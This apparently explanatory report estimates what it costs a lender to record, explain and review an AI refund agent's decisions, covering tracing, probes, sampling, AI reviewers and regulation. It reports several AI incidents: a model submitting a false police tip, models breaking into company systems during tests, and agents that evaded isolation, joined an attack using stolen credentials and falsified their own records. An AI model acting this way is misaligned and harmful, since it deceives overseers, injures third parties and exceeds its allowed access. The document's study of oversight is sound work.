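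Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in another Qwen model. Using only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing two similar refund disputes would be harder. The researchers also switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they tested, which increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

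The 7.8% is still a lot to read. It amounts to 320 active neurons per layer for every token, which would be 12,800 in a model with 40 layers. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

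If neurons are mostly readable, setting up tracing becomes much cheaper. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training replacement features takes about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful GPU, for a model with two billion weights, and 3,844 hours for one with nine billion. At an illustrative $3 an hour, that is $630 and $11,500, and a lender might have to pay again whenever it changed models. Neurons are already in the model, so they don't require this training. They also need no error nodes, because they are part of the original calculation. An organisation could describe them once and reuse the descriptions for every decision.

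Readable neurons wouldn't explain attention, however. A customer also couldn't learn why she didn't get her money from a list of 12,800 accurate descriptions. A person or program would still have to work out which neurons mattered, how they combined, and what short statement would be true of all of them together. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a single fact wrong, so that statement may have to cover many neurons.

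### Checking for one thing at a time

An organisation that wants to know only whether a particular property is present can use a probe. A probe takes the activations at one point in the network, h, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and raises a flag if

w·h + b > threshold

Suppose a probe for signs of a legal threat uses three activations, h = (2, −1, 3), with weights w = (0.5, 1, 0.4), bias b = −0.7 and a threshold of 0. The result is 1 − 1 + 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the software flags the message. To find w and b, the lender would collect messages with and without legal threats, save the model's activations for each, and fit the values that best separate the two groups.

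A real probe might use 8,000 activations, which takes about 16,000 operations. The model performs nearly nine million times as many operations per token, so the lender could run dozens of probes on every step of every run at almost no cost. The main expense is labelling the examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to avoid that expense by selecting existing neurons to use as detectors. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

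Companies already use related methods. According to the notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two Goodfire employees, the Japanese company Rakuten checks a model's internals for personal data to avoid passing private information to outside suppliers. The notes also mention that classifiers trained on raw activations sometimes detect such data better than classifiers that use learned features.

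But a probe detects a property without explaining the decision. A probe for a customer's nationality may raise a flag because her passport is in the file, even if the agent didn't use it. In the hiring tests described earlier, a probe could probably have detected each applicant's race from the name, but pairs of résumés were needed to show that race changed the result. A flag is therefore best treated as a reason to rerun the case with that fact changed.

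### Who has the activations

The lender can't do any of this with its hosted model, because the provider doesn't give it the weights or activations. Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes *circuit-tracer*, publicly released software that works on popular open-weight models. The software also needs a set of replacement features already trained for the model being traced.

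A lender could negotiate a contract under which the provider runs probes or traces a disputed decision on request, but the lender would then have to trust the provider's account of its own product. Running the same file through an open-weight model and tracing that would explain that model's decision, not the provider's. Rudin's objection to the imitation of COMPAS was similar.

The lender could instead run the agent on an open-weight model. A model with 70 billion weights fits on four 80-gigabyte GPUs, with memory left for customers' conversations. At $3 an hour per GPU, that costs $288 a day. The lender would probably need several sets of four GPUs for its busiest hours, and engineers to maintain them. It would also have to test the agent again, because a different model will decide some disputes differently.

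It's much cheaper for the lender to save the text and settings, and recalculate the activations for the few decisions that someone questions, than to store all the activations. If the model has 80 layers with 8,000 activations each, at two bytes per activation, every token produces 1.28 megabytes. The agent's 250 million new tokens a day would produce 320,000 gigabytes, and storing that one day's data would cost $6,400 a month at the earlier price of 2 cents per gigabyte.

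### Tracing 10,000 runs a day

No published figure covers the cost of tracing an agent like the lender's, but a rough estimate is possible. A graph explains only one token, so the cheapest plan is to trace the token at which the agent pays or declines. The estimate assumes that:

- the agent runs on the 70-billion-weight model and reads 24,000 tokens before its final step
- the software works backwards from the output through only the 80 to 585 most influential features or neurons, with one pass through the network for each
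- a pass takes as many operations as reading the text once, and a GPU does 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, the rate implied by Ameisen and colleagues' training estimates
- labelling costs 5 to 60 cents a graph, as Patel and colleagues found
- the lender tests each graph with ten interventions, each of which takes one more pass

One pass takes 24,000 × 140 billion = 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations and costs about half a cent. The last column is for tracing one token in each of the 20 steps, when the agent has read 14,500 tokens on average.

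| Daily cost | One token per run | One token per step |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating the graphs | $4,500 to $33,000 | $54,000 to $396,000 |
| Labelling them automatically | $500 to $6,000 | $10,000 to $120,000 |
| Testing them | $600 | $7,000 |
| Total | $5,500 to $39,000 | $71,000 to $523,000 |

Tracing every active feature, instead of only the most influential ones, would cost far more. At about a hundred active features per token, the final step has 2.4 million active features, and a full graph of that step's one token would cost about $13,000.

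The actual cost could easily be several times higher or lower. The range of 80 to 585 features comes from short sentences and a small model, and a long refund file would probably need more. But passes that start early in the text or in the network are shorter than the estimate assumes. The table also leaves out the cost of training any replacement features.

Having people read every graph would be impractical. At one to two hours each, the day's 10,000 graphs would need 1,250 to 2,500 analysts working eight-hour days. Automatic labelling removes most of that work, but nobody has shown that it produces reliable explanations of long business decisions. If the success rate were still one in four, 7,500 of the 10,000 runs would have a graph but no satisfactory explanation.

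Tracing a single disputed refund would be affordable, at a few dollars of computing and a morning of an analyst's time. But if the auditor already suspects that last year's claims counted against the customer, it is simpler to remove the note about them and rerun the final step 100 times, for about $5. Tracing is more useful when the agent has made a strange decision and nobody can guess which part of the file to change.

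## Who reads the records, and how well

The lender can rerun or trace a refund once somebody doubts it. A customer whose refund the agent wrongly declined may complain, but a customer who received £240 too much probably won't. Unless someone reads the records, the lender may never learn of the overpayment.

Reading every run's record is expensive. At five minutes a run, 10,000 runs a day take 833 hours to review, a day's work for 104 people. At an illustrative $30 an hour, that costs $25,000 a day. The 20 steps of a run add about 20,000 tokens of text, or 15,000 words, which take an hour to read at 250 words a minute. In five minutes, a reviewer can check the amount, the approval and the delivery record, but not the whole conversation.

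The lender has cheaper options. It can read a random sample, have software check every run against fixed rules, have another language model read the runs, or make the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts.

### A false tip to the police

Even a company that builds language models can take weeks to notice a serious action by one of them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

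The police also had a record of the false tip, but for ten weeks neither they nor Anthropic knew they had stored it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the submission in the website's tip records after Anthropic alerted them. It was labelled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

A check against fixed rules might have missed it as well. The model's instructions, quoted by ABC News, barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Software that looked for logins and purchases would probably have passed the run, but a person who read the form would have seen the problem at once.

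Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had acknowledged a gap in the company's monitoring of evaluations, the tests it runs on its models. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards, on only a sample of transcripts. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders even if nobody reads the transcripts.

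### How large a sample has to be

If a fraction p of runs is faulty, a random sample of n runs contains at least one faulty run with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of including one, the lender needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p when faults are rare. The table uses five minutes a run and $30 an hour.

| The fault affects | Runs to read | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
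| 1 run in 10 | 29 | 2.4 | $73 |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 25 | $750 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 | $7,500 |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2,496 | $75,000 |

These numbers assume that the reviewer recognises every faulty run. A reviewer who spots only 90% of them would have to read 3,328 runs to catch a fault that affects one in 1,000.

A sample of this size is meant to find one example, and most of the other cases go unread. Suppose 10 of each day's 10,000 runs are bad and the lender reads 300 runs a day. After ten days it has read 3,000 runs and probably found about three bad ones, which leaves about 97 undetected. If the three have something in common, such as a misread clause in the refund policy, the lender can search the whole log for runs that used that clause. If they are unrelated, it has learned how often the agent goes wrong but not where to look for the rest.

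The lender can find more faults per hour by reading the runs most likely to contain them. Suppose eight of the ten bad runs are among the day's 500 refunds above £200. By the same formula, reading 186 of those refunds gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one. However, a lender that reads only large refunds learns nothing about small ones, so part of the sample should stay random.

### When almost every run is fine

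Software can check all 10,000 runs against simple rules for almost nothing, for example by matching every refund above £200 to an approval. A language model can look for problems that are harder to write as rules, such as an agent ignoring a customer's evidence. At the prices assumed earlier, $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, a model that reads 25,000 tokens and writes a 500-token verdict costs 5.5 cents a run, or $550 a day.

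If 10 of 10,000 runs are bad, and the AI reviewer catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will flag about 9 bad runs and 100 good ones. Most of its flags will therefore be false.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound runs | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

Of the 109 flagged runs, 9 (8%) are bad and the rest are false alarms. If an analyst spends 20 minutes on each flag, the follow-up takes 36 hours of work a day and costs $1,090, or about $120 for each bad run found. This is far cheaper than reading every run.

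To lighten that load, the lender should reduce false alarms. If the AI reviewer wrongly flagged 0.1% of sound runs instead of 1%, the analysts would get 19 flags a day, nearly half of them for bad runs, and follow-up would take about six hours. If it caught all ten bad runs but still wrongly flagged 1% of sound runs, they would get 110 flags a day, 91% of them false.

If a second AI review of the 109 flags had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about eight bad runs and one sound one would remain flagged. But two copies of the same model are likely to misread the same passage in the same way, so the second review may remove far fewer false alarms.

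Analysts who mostly see false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. When Anthropic used automated monitors to check the tasks on which it trains its models, it found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. If the lender's analysts dismissed a third of the true flags, they would catch six of the ten bad runs instead of nine.

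Anthropic has also had to search for much rarer events. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The scan, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed that set in August while collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

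The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, ruled out 98% of the transcripts, and Claude reviewed the remaining 9.2 million. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 92,000 false alarms to check.

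Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but the test is small. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four.

### An audit of 1,200 agents

A review becomes much harder when many agents act together. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to reconstruct what happened.

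Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, often many millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This took roughly $400,000 of AI usage, which OpenAI provided free.

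#### Finding out what was missing

The investigators first had to find out how much of the record they had. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could at first trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

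OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen only because the agent had used the message board. METR already had some of them. This time METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The lender could run the same test by picking 100 refunds at random from its bank statement and looking for the run behind each.

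METR learned only from the fuller set that agents had successfully altered some of their own records. More than 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but it can't rule out subtler ones. Protecting the log from later changes wouldn't help here, because the entries were false when the software recorded them.

The transcripts also had no time stamps for single actions, only approximate start and end times. METR estimated when each action took place from moments when an agent saw a clock. When it tested the method on known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. If the lender's log had the same gap, an auditor might not be able to tell whether a manager approved a refund before or after the agent paid it.

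#### Mistakes by the AI reviewers

METR's AI reviewers made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception overlooked the falsified tool calls, and even a later search designed to find them missed some.

The reviewing model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second AI reviewer, using the same model, look at the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

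METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol was deliberately misleading it, since the model was also under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. But the investigators had no practical alternative to using it. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 160 years to finish them.

METR depended on OpenAI for access as well as data. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, and the two agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and editing decisions. A firm that audits the lender's agent would face similar pressure if it hoped to be hired again.

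#### Why $300 a transcript is not a normal price

METR's review cost about $300 per transcript ($400,000 for 1,300 transcripts), but an ordinary review costs far less. METR ran 12 searches over the whole set, traced messages from agent to agent and rebuilt the timeline, so the $300 covered many readings of each transcript. The transcripts also averaged five million tokens, far longer than the lender's. At the same cost per token, reviewing a 25,000-token refund run would cost about $1.50.

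On the other hand, the $400,000 covers only AI usage, not the time of the investigators or of the OpenAI staff who collected the data and answered questions. Even at $1.50 a run, the lender would pay about $15,000 a day to examine all its runs this closely, compared with $550 for an AI reviewer to read each one once.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

A person who follows up a flag or approves a refund usually sees an AI system's recommendation, often with its reasons. Recent experiments provide little evidence that these reasons make a wrong recommendation easier to spot.

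*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared people who received AI advice with and without written explanations. Explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. According to the paper, the overall improvement should not be read as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

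People may like explanations that don't improve their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated having explanations as more useful than having none, but the explanations made no measurable difference to how often they relied on wrong advice.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests one reason. The researchers tracked participants' eyes while the participants considered AI advice about shift plans. When the advice came with an explanation, participants spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the plan, but the number of suggestions they accepted did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that participants took the explanation as reassurance and did not weigh it as evidence. A manager at the lender could similarly read the agent's paragraph about the missing desk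 and never open the courier's record.

Whether an explanation misleads people seems to depend on their experience with AI and on the explanation's format. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. When the AI was wrong and explained itself in text, people without AI experience switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for experienced users. Experienced users switched more often when the explanation was a bar chart, in 59.0% of cases. A format that works well for the lender's data scientists may therefore work poorly for its branch managers.

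In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice (correlation 0.425). Some participants took a logical fallacy in the AI's explanation as a sign that its verdict was unreliable. This check works only when the reasoning behind a wrong decision is visibly bad, and a language model can write convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

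Some earlier studies are more favourable. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites work in which causal explanations helped people notice when an AI was unreliable, and in which people questioned the AI's decision more when a visual and a written explanation conflicted. Explanations can therefore help, but an organisation has to test its own before relying on them. It can give staff past cases, some with wrong recommendations, and compare how many errors they catch with and without the explanations.

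Other changes to the screen or the task may help more. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research showing that people reject more wrong answers from language models when they can see sources. Making it more worthwhile to check can also reduce over-reliance, and so can prompting people to deliberate, although they tend to like such systems less. For a refund, the lender could show the manager the courier's record and the policy clause, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the agent's recommendation. Each approval would take longer, and the managers might well complain.

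### Approval before the agent acts

Reviewing a log can reveal a bad payment only after the money has gone. If the agent must wait for approval, a person can stop the payment. In *Why human approval is not enough*, Sandle (2026) suggests that organisations first ask whether the reviewer can understand why the agent reached its conclusion. They also need to ask whether the reviewer has time to look.

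Approving the lender's 500 daily refunds above £200 would take 42 hours at five minutes each, which is a day's work for about five people. At 30 seconds each, one person could approve them all in just over four hours, but would hardly have time to open each delivery record. Approving every run would again take 833 hours.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests out of habit after seeing many harmless ones. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 should be refused. At 500 requests a day, the lender's managers would see one of these every two days on average. A manager who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time. The experiments on explanations show how people treat AI advice, but they don't measure how much less carefully a manager reads the 400th request of the day than the first.

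Software can reduce the number of requests by deciding which actions need a person. After the break-ins during its tests, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If the lender held back payments in the same way, false alarms would affect customers as well as analysts. With the AI reviewer from the earlier example, about 100 customers a day would wait for a person to check a run that had nothing wrong with it.

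The lender can measure fatigue directly by planting test requests. Each day it could add five policy-breaking refund requests to the managers' queue, without telling them which ones. After 20 days it would have 100 results. If the managers had refused 60 of the test requests, their true refusal rate for such requests would probably be between 50% and 70%. Five extra requests among 500 would take little time. The payment system would have to recognise the test requests, so that a mistaken approval didn't send anyone money.

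## The total cost and how organisations choose what to cover

The lender pays for approvals, samples, AI reviewers, the log and the refusal letters out of the same money, so it needs one annual budget for all of them. The budget below covers its 10,000 agent runs a day and assumes that its scoring model refuses 100,000 loan applications a year.

### One year's budget

The most important price is that of an hour of a reviewer's time. American compliance officers, who do similar work, earn a median of $38.81 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Compliance Officers*. Employers also pay for benefits such as insurance and pensions, which make up 30% of private employers' labour costs according to the same agency's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). An hour therefore costs 38.81 / 0.7, or about $55, so the $30 assumed in the earlier sums looks low.

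The AI prices given earlier are better supported. Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026), a blog post by Finout, which sells software for tracking such bills.

The costs are in thousands of dollars a year. The fourth column assumes that refunds and loan applications both rise tenfold, and that engineering and audit costs then rise by half.

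| Line | Assumptions | Today | Ten times the volume | AI prices fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Two servers at $0.30 an hour check and log every tool call | 5 | 53 | 5 |
| Storage | The full text at every step, at the earlier prices | 3 | 26 | 3 |
| Explanations for refused applicants | 5 cents of computing each; 2% ask for more, which takes staff 30 minutes | 60 | 600 | 60 |
| AI review | Every run, at 5.5 cents | 201 | 2,008 | 20 |
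| Human follow-up | 109 flags a day, 20 minutes each | 729 | 7,294 | 729 |
| Random sample | 300 runs a week, 5 minutes each | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Reruns | 2,000 disputed refunds a year, $5 each | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Engineering | Two engineers at $200,000 each | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Outside audit | 400 hours at $250 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Total | | 1,580 | 10,903 | 1,390 |

The wage and the AI prices are real, but the volumes, error rates, engineering costs and audit fees are guesses that another lender should replace with its own figures. Without the loan explanations, the total is about 42 cents per agent run. At ten times the volume it falls to 28 cents, because the costs of the engineers, the auditor and the random sample don't grow with the number of runs.

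Human follow-up takes 46% of the budget today and would take 67% at ten times the volume. Recording and storage together take 0.5%. A 90% fall in AI prices would reduce the total by only 12%, because most of the money goes on people.

Such a fall is realistic. Finout prices Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at a tenth of Haiku 4.5 and a twentieth of Sonnet 5.5. If the lender used Haiku 5.5 as its reviewer, the cost of AI review would drop from $201,000 to $10,000. But if the cheaper model wrongly flagged 2% of sound runs instead of 1%, the extra follow-up would cost about $669,000. The lender would do better to spend more on AI by having a stronger model reread the 109 flagged runs. At Claude Fable 5.1's price of $10 and $50 per million tokens, this would cost $11,000 a year. If it removed half the false alarms and no genuine ones, it would save about $335,000 of staff time.

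The budget leaves out the time managers spend approving refunds above £200. At five minutes each, 500 approvals a day would cost $836,000 a year. Most lenders would want someone to check large refunds even if a human clerk had proposed them, so only part of that sum is a cost of using AI.

### What others have estimated

The best-known official cost figures predate the AI Act. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated for the European Commission the annual cost of five proposed requirements for an average AI system worth €170,000.

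| Requirement | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Providing information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total cost is 17% of the system's value. It falls to 11% in the study's forecast for 2025, which allows for work companies would do anyway. The record-keeping figure covers 37 hours of work at €32 an hour and 5% of a data officer's time. The human oversight figure covers 10% of a data scientist's time, 27 hours of other work and €500 of software.

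These figures are the same whether a system makes a hundred decisions a year or millions. The lender's follow-up alone takes 13,262 hours a year, or more than six full-time jobs. Much of the gap between these figures and the lender's arises because Renda and colleagues priced compliance with a proposed law, while the lender's budget is for finding bad refunds. Renda and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not know what kind of oversight the law would demand. They listed redesigning a system to make it explainable as a possible cost but did not price it.

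The figures caused a dispute at the time. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, defended a higher estimate. It included the hundreds of thousands of euros needed to set up a quality management system. Commission staff called that misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. ITIF receives some of its funding from technology companies, which benefit from high estimates of regulatory costs, while the Commission was proposing the law and had reason to prefer low ones. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* adds that the 2021 study counted only compliance costs and not wider effects, such as the share of those costs that companies pass on to consumers.

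The European Commission reused the old numbers when it proposed the amendment that became law in July 2026. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the changes would save €297 million to €433 million a year. Almost all of this came from two changes. Dropping companies' duty to train their staff in AI accounted for €223 million, assuming the duty cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000. Delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards were ready accounted for another €68 million to €204 million.

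Lighter documentation for slightly larger companies contributed only €2.5 million. The Commission assumed a 25% saving on the 2021 costs of documentation and providing information, about €8,000 together, and multiplied the resulting €2,000 by 1,250 companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the savings estimates for the wider package as overly simplistic and one-sided. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that record-keeping is a small part of what the AI Act costs companies.

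Figures from consultants and insurers need more caution. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a Deloitte finding that 21% of companies have a mature way of governing agents. Deloitte sells advice on how to set up such governance. The article also cites a report by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, and MIT that American lawsuits over generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few people used generative AI in 2021, so the growth started from a very low base.

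### Costs that never appear on an invoice

Requiring explanations and audits can also make a service slower or worse. Renda and colleagues collected such complaints from a public consultation on the planned law. Some respondents warned that human oversight could be harmful where a system has to react very quickly, and that people might make its output less accurate. Others objected that making results reproducible would require them to keep every intermediate version of a system, and feared that developers would resort to very basic techniques. Many respondents had a commercial interest in lighter rules. Few of the complaints included numbers, but the lender can estimate the effects on its own service.

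Delay is easy to measure. Writing out reasons at every step adds a minute to each run, or 167 hours of waiting a day across 10,000 customers.

A less accurate model can cost more than the entire audit. Suppose the lender approves 100,000 loans a year and loses $2,500 on each default. If a readable scoring model raised the default rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the lender would lose another $250,000 a year, and a rise of half a point would lose it $1.25 million. If Rudin is right that readable models can be just as accurate on credit data, the loss is zero, so the lender should test both kinds before it decides. For the agent, an open-weight model whose reasoning an auditor can read in full might make ten more wrong payments a day. At $100 each, they would cost $365,000 a year.

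The largest hidden cost is the savings an organisation loses by not automating. If a member of staff paid $30 an hour takes ten minutes to settle a dispute, that costs $5. The agent reads 290,000 tokens in a run and writes perhaps 3,000, which costs 61 cents, or less with Anthropic's discount for rereading the same text. Auditing adds 42 cents, bringing the total to $1.03, so the cost of auditing is unlikely to make the agent uneconomic. If the lender kept the work with people because nobody could fully explain the agent, it would give up savings of about $14.5 million a year. This assumes that the agent settles disputes as well as staff do, which the lender would have to test.

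### What poor records and poor reasons have cost

Earnest, an American student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle claims about its lending, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, details the allegations, which Earnest denies.

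Until 2018, the office alleges, Earnest's staff could override the scoring model's recommendation to approve or refuse a loan. The company had no written policy on when to do so and no practice for recording overrides. When staff refused an applicant, they picked reasons from a menu that sometimes left out factors the model used, such as the applicant's school. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model produced no specific reason, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that result.

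The $2.5 million also settled claims of racial discrimination and of automatic refusals based on immigration status, so the amount attributable to bad records is unknown. But the settlement requires Earnest to document every algorithmic lending decision and keep those records, which an auditor would have wanted, for four years after the decision. They must include each applicant's model inputs, the model's prediction and how Earnest used it.

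Poor explanations alone can also be expensive. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, fined a financial company €492,000 (*Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The company's software had refused credit cards to several people with good credit standing. When they asked why, the company's answers were too general for them to understand the decision, according to the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*. The authority reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated. Together they drafted wording that explains refusals clearly to applicants without revealing the company's legitimate secrets. The authority also expects companies to keep enough resources to explain individual cases. Even at one dollar to the euro, the fine would have paid for the lender's explanations for eight years.

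A lender can't count on its suppliers or insurers to pay such bills. The American Banker article warns that suppliers' contracts cap the suppliers' liability at 12 months of fees, and that American insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

Still, the risk of a fine justifies only part of the budget. If the lender faced a one-in-20 chance each year of paying $2.5 million, the expected loss would be $125,000. That is more than the $68,000 it spends on recording, storage and explanations, but not enough to cover all the engineering behind them. It is also far less than the $930,000 spent on AI review and follow-up, so the errors found have to justify that spending. At nine bad runs a day, review and follow-up cost $283 per bad run. Finding a mistaken $100 refund is therefore worth the cost only if it leads to a fault the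 lender can fix.

### Matching effort to risk

The lender can find most of the errors for much less. Suppose again that eight of the day's ten bad runs are among the 500 refunds above £200, and that the AI reviewer reads only those. With the same error rates, it finds about seven bad runs a day and raises five false alarms.

| What the AI reviewer reads | Review and follow-up, a year | Bad runs found, a year | Cost of each |
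|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above £200 | $91,000 | 2,628 | $35 |
| All other runs | $839,000 | 657 | $1,277 |

Reviewing only the large refunds would cut the total budget from $1.58 million to about $740,000. The lender would still record everything, because it can't later collect a field it didn't save. It would also keep its random sample of all runs.

Applied to the lender's other decisions, the same reasoning might give this policy:

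| Action | Record | Explain | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a delivery date | Every step | No | After an incident, or if the run is in the random sample |
| Refund up to £200 | Every step | A short reason; a rerun if the customer disputes it | Fixed rules on every run, random sample |
| Refund above £200 | Every step and the approval | A short reason for the manager | Manager before payment, AI reviewer afterwards |
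| Refuse a loan | Inputs, model version, score, any override | Main reasons and what would have changed the result | Yearly test for discrimination, a person on appeal |
| Close a customer's account | Every step | Full reasons | The agent may only prepare the file, and a person decides |

The agent is not allowed to make the decision in the last row, because a wrongly closed account can leave someone unable to pay rent before anyone reads the log.

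Canada's federal government has used such a scheme for years. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Renda and colleagues describe as one of the first regulatory frameworks of its kind, sorts government systems by their likely impact. As first issued, it had four levels. At the lowest, a department could explain common results on a web page of frequently asked questions. At the second, it had to explain a refusal to anyone who asked. At the top two, it had to include an explanation with every refusal, and a person had to make the final decision.

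American bank regulators treat scoring models similarly. Under their April 2026 guidance, a bank judges a model's importance by its purpose and how much business depends on it, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). For an unimportant model, it may be enough to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it important. The previous guidance called for a review of every model at least once a year, but the new guidance sets no timetable.

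### Should the lender cover everything?

The American Banker article calls for nearly full coverage. It says banks should have an auditable inventory of every AI tool their staff use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work devices. They should also be able to name one accountable person, not a committee, for every agent in a critical process. The article's best argument is that agents work in networks, where one agent's output becomes another's input, so a tool that looks harmless can cause a serious mistake further along. For example, if the agent that looks up delivery dates reads them wrongly, the agent that pays refunds will pay the wrong people.

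This is a good argument for recording everything and naming someone responsible, both of which are cheap. It doesn't justify explaining or reading everything. Having people read every run would cost the lender $16.7 million a year at $55 an hour. Tracing one token per run inside the network would cost roughly $2 million to $14 million by the earlier estimate, and many of the traces would explain little.

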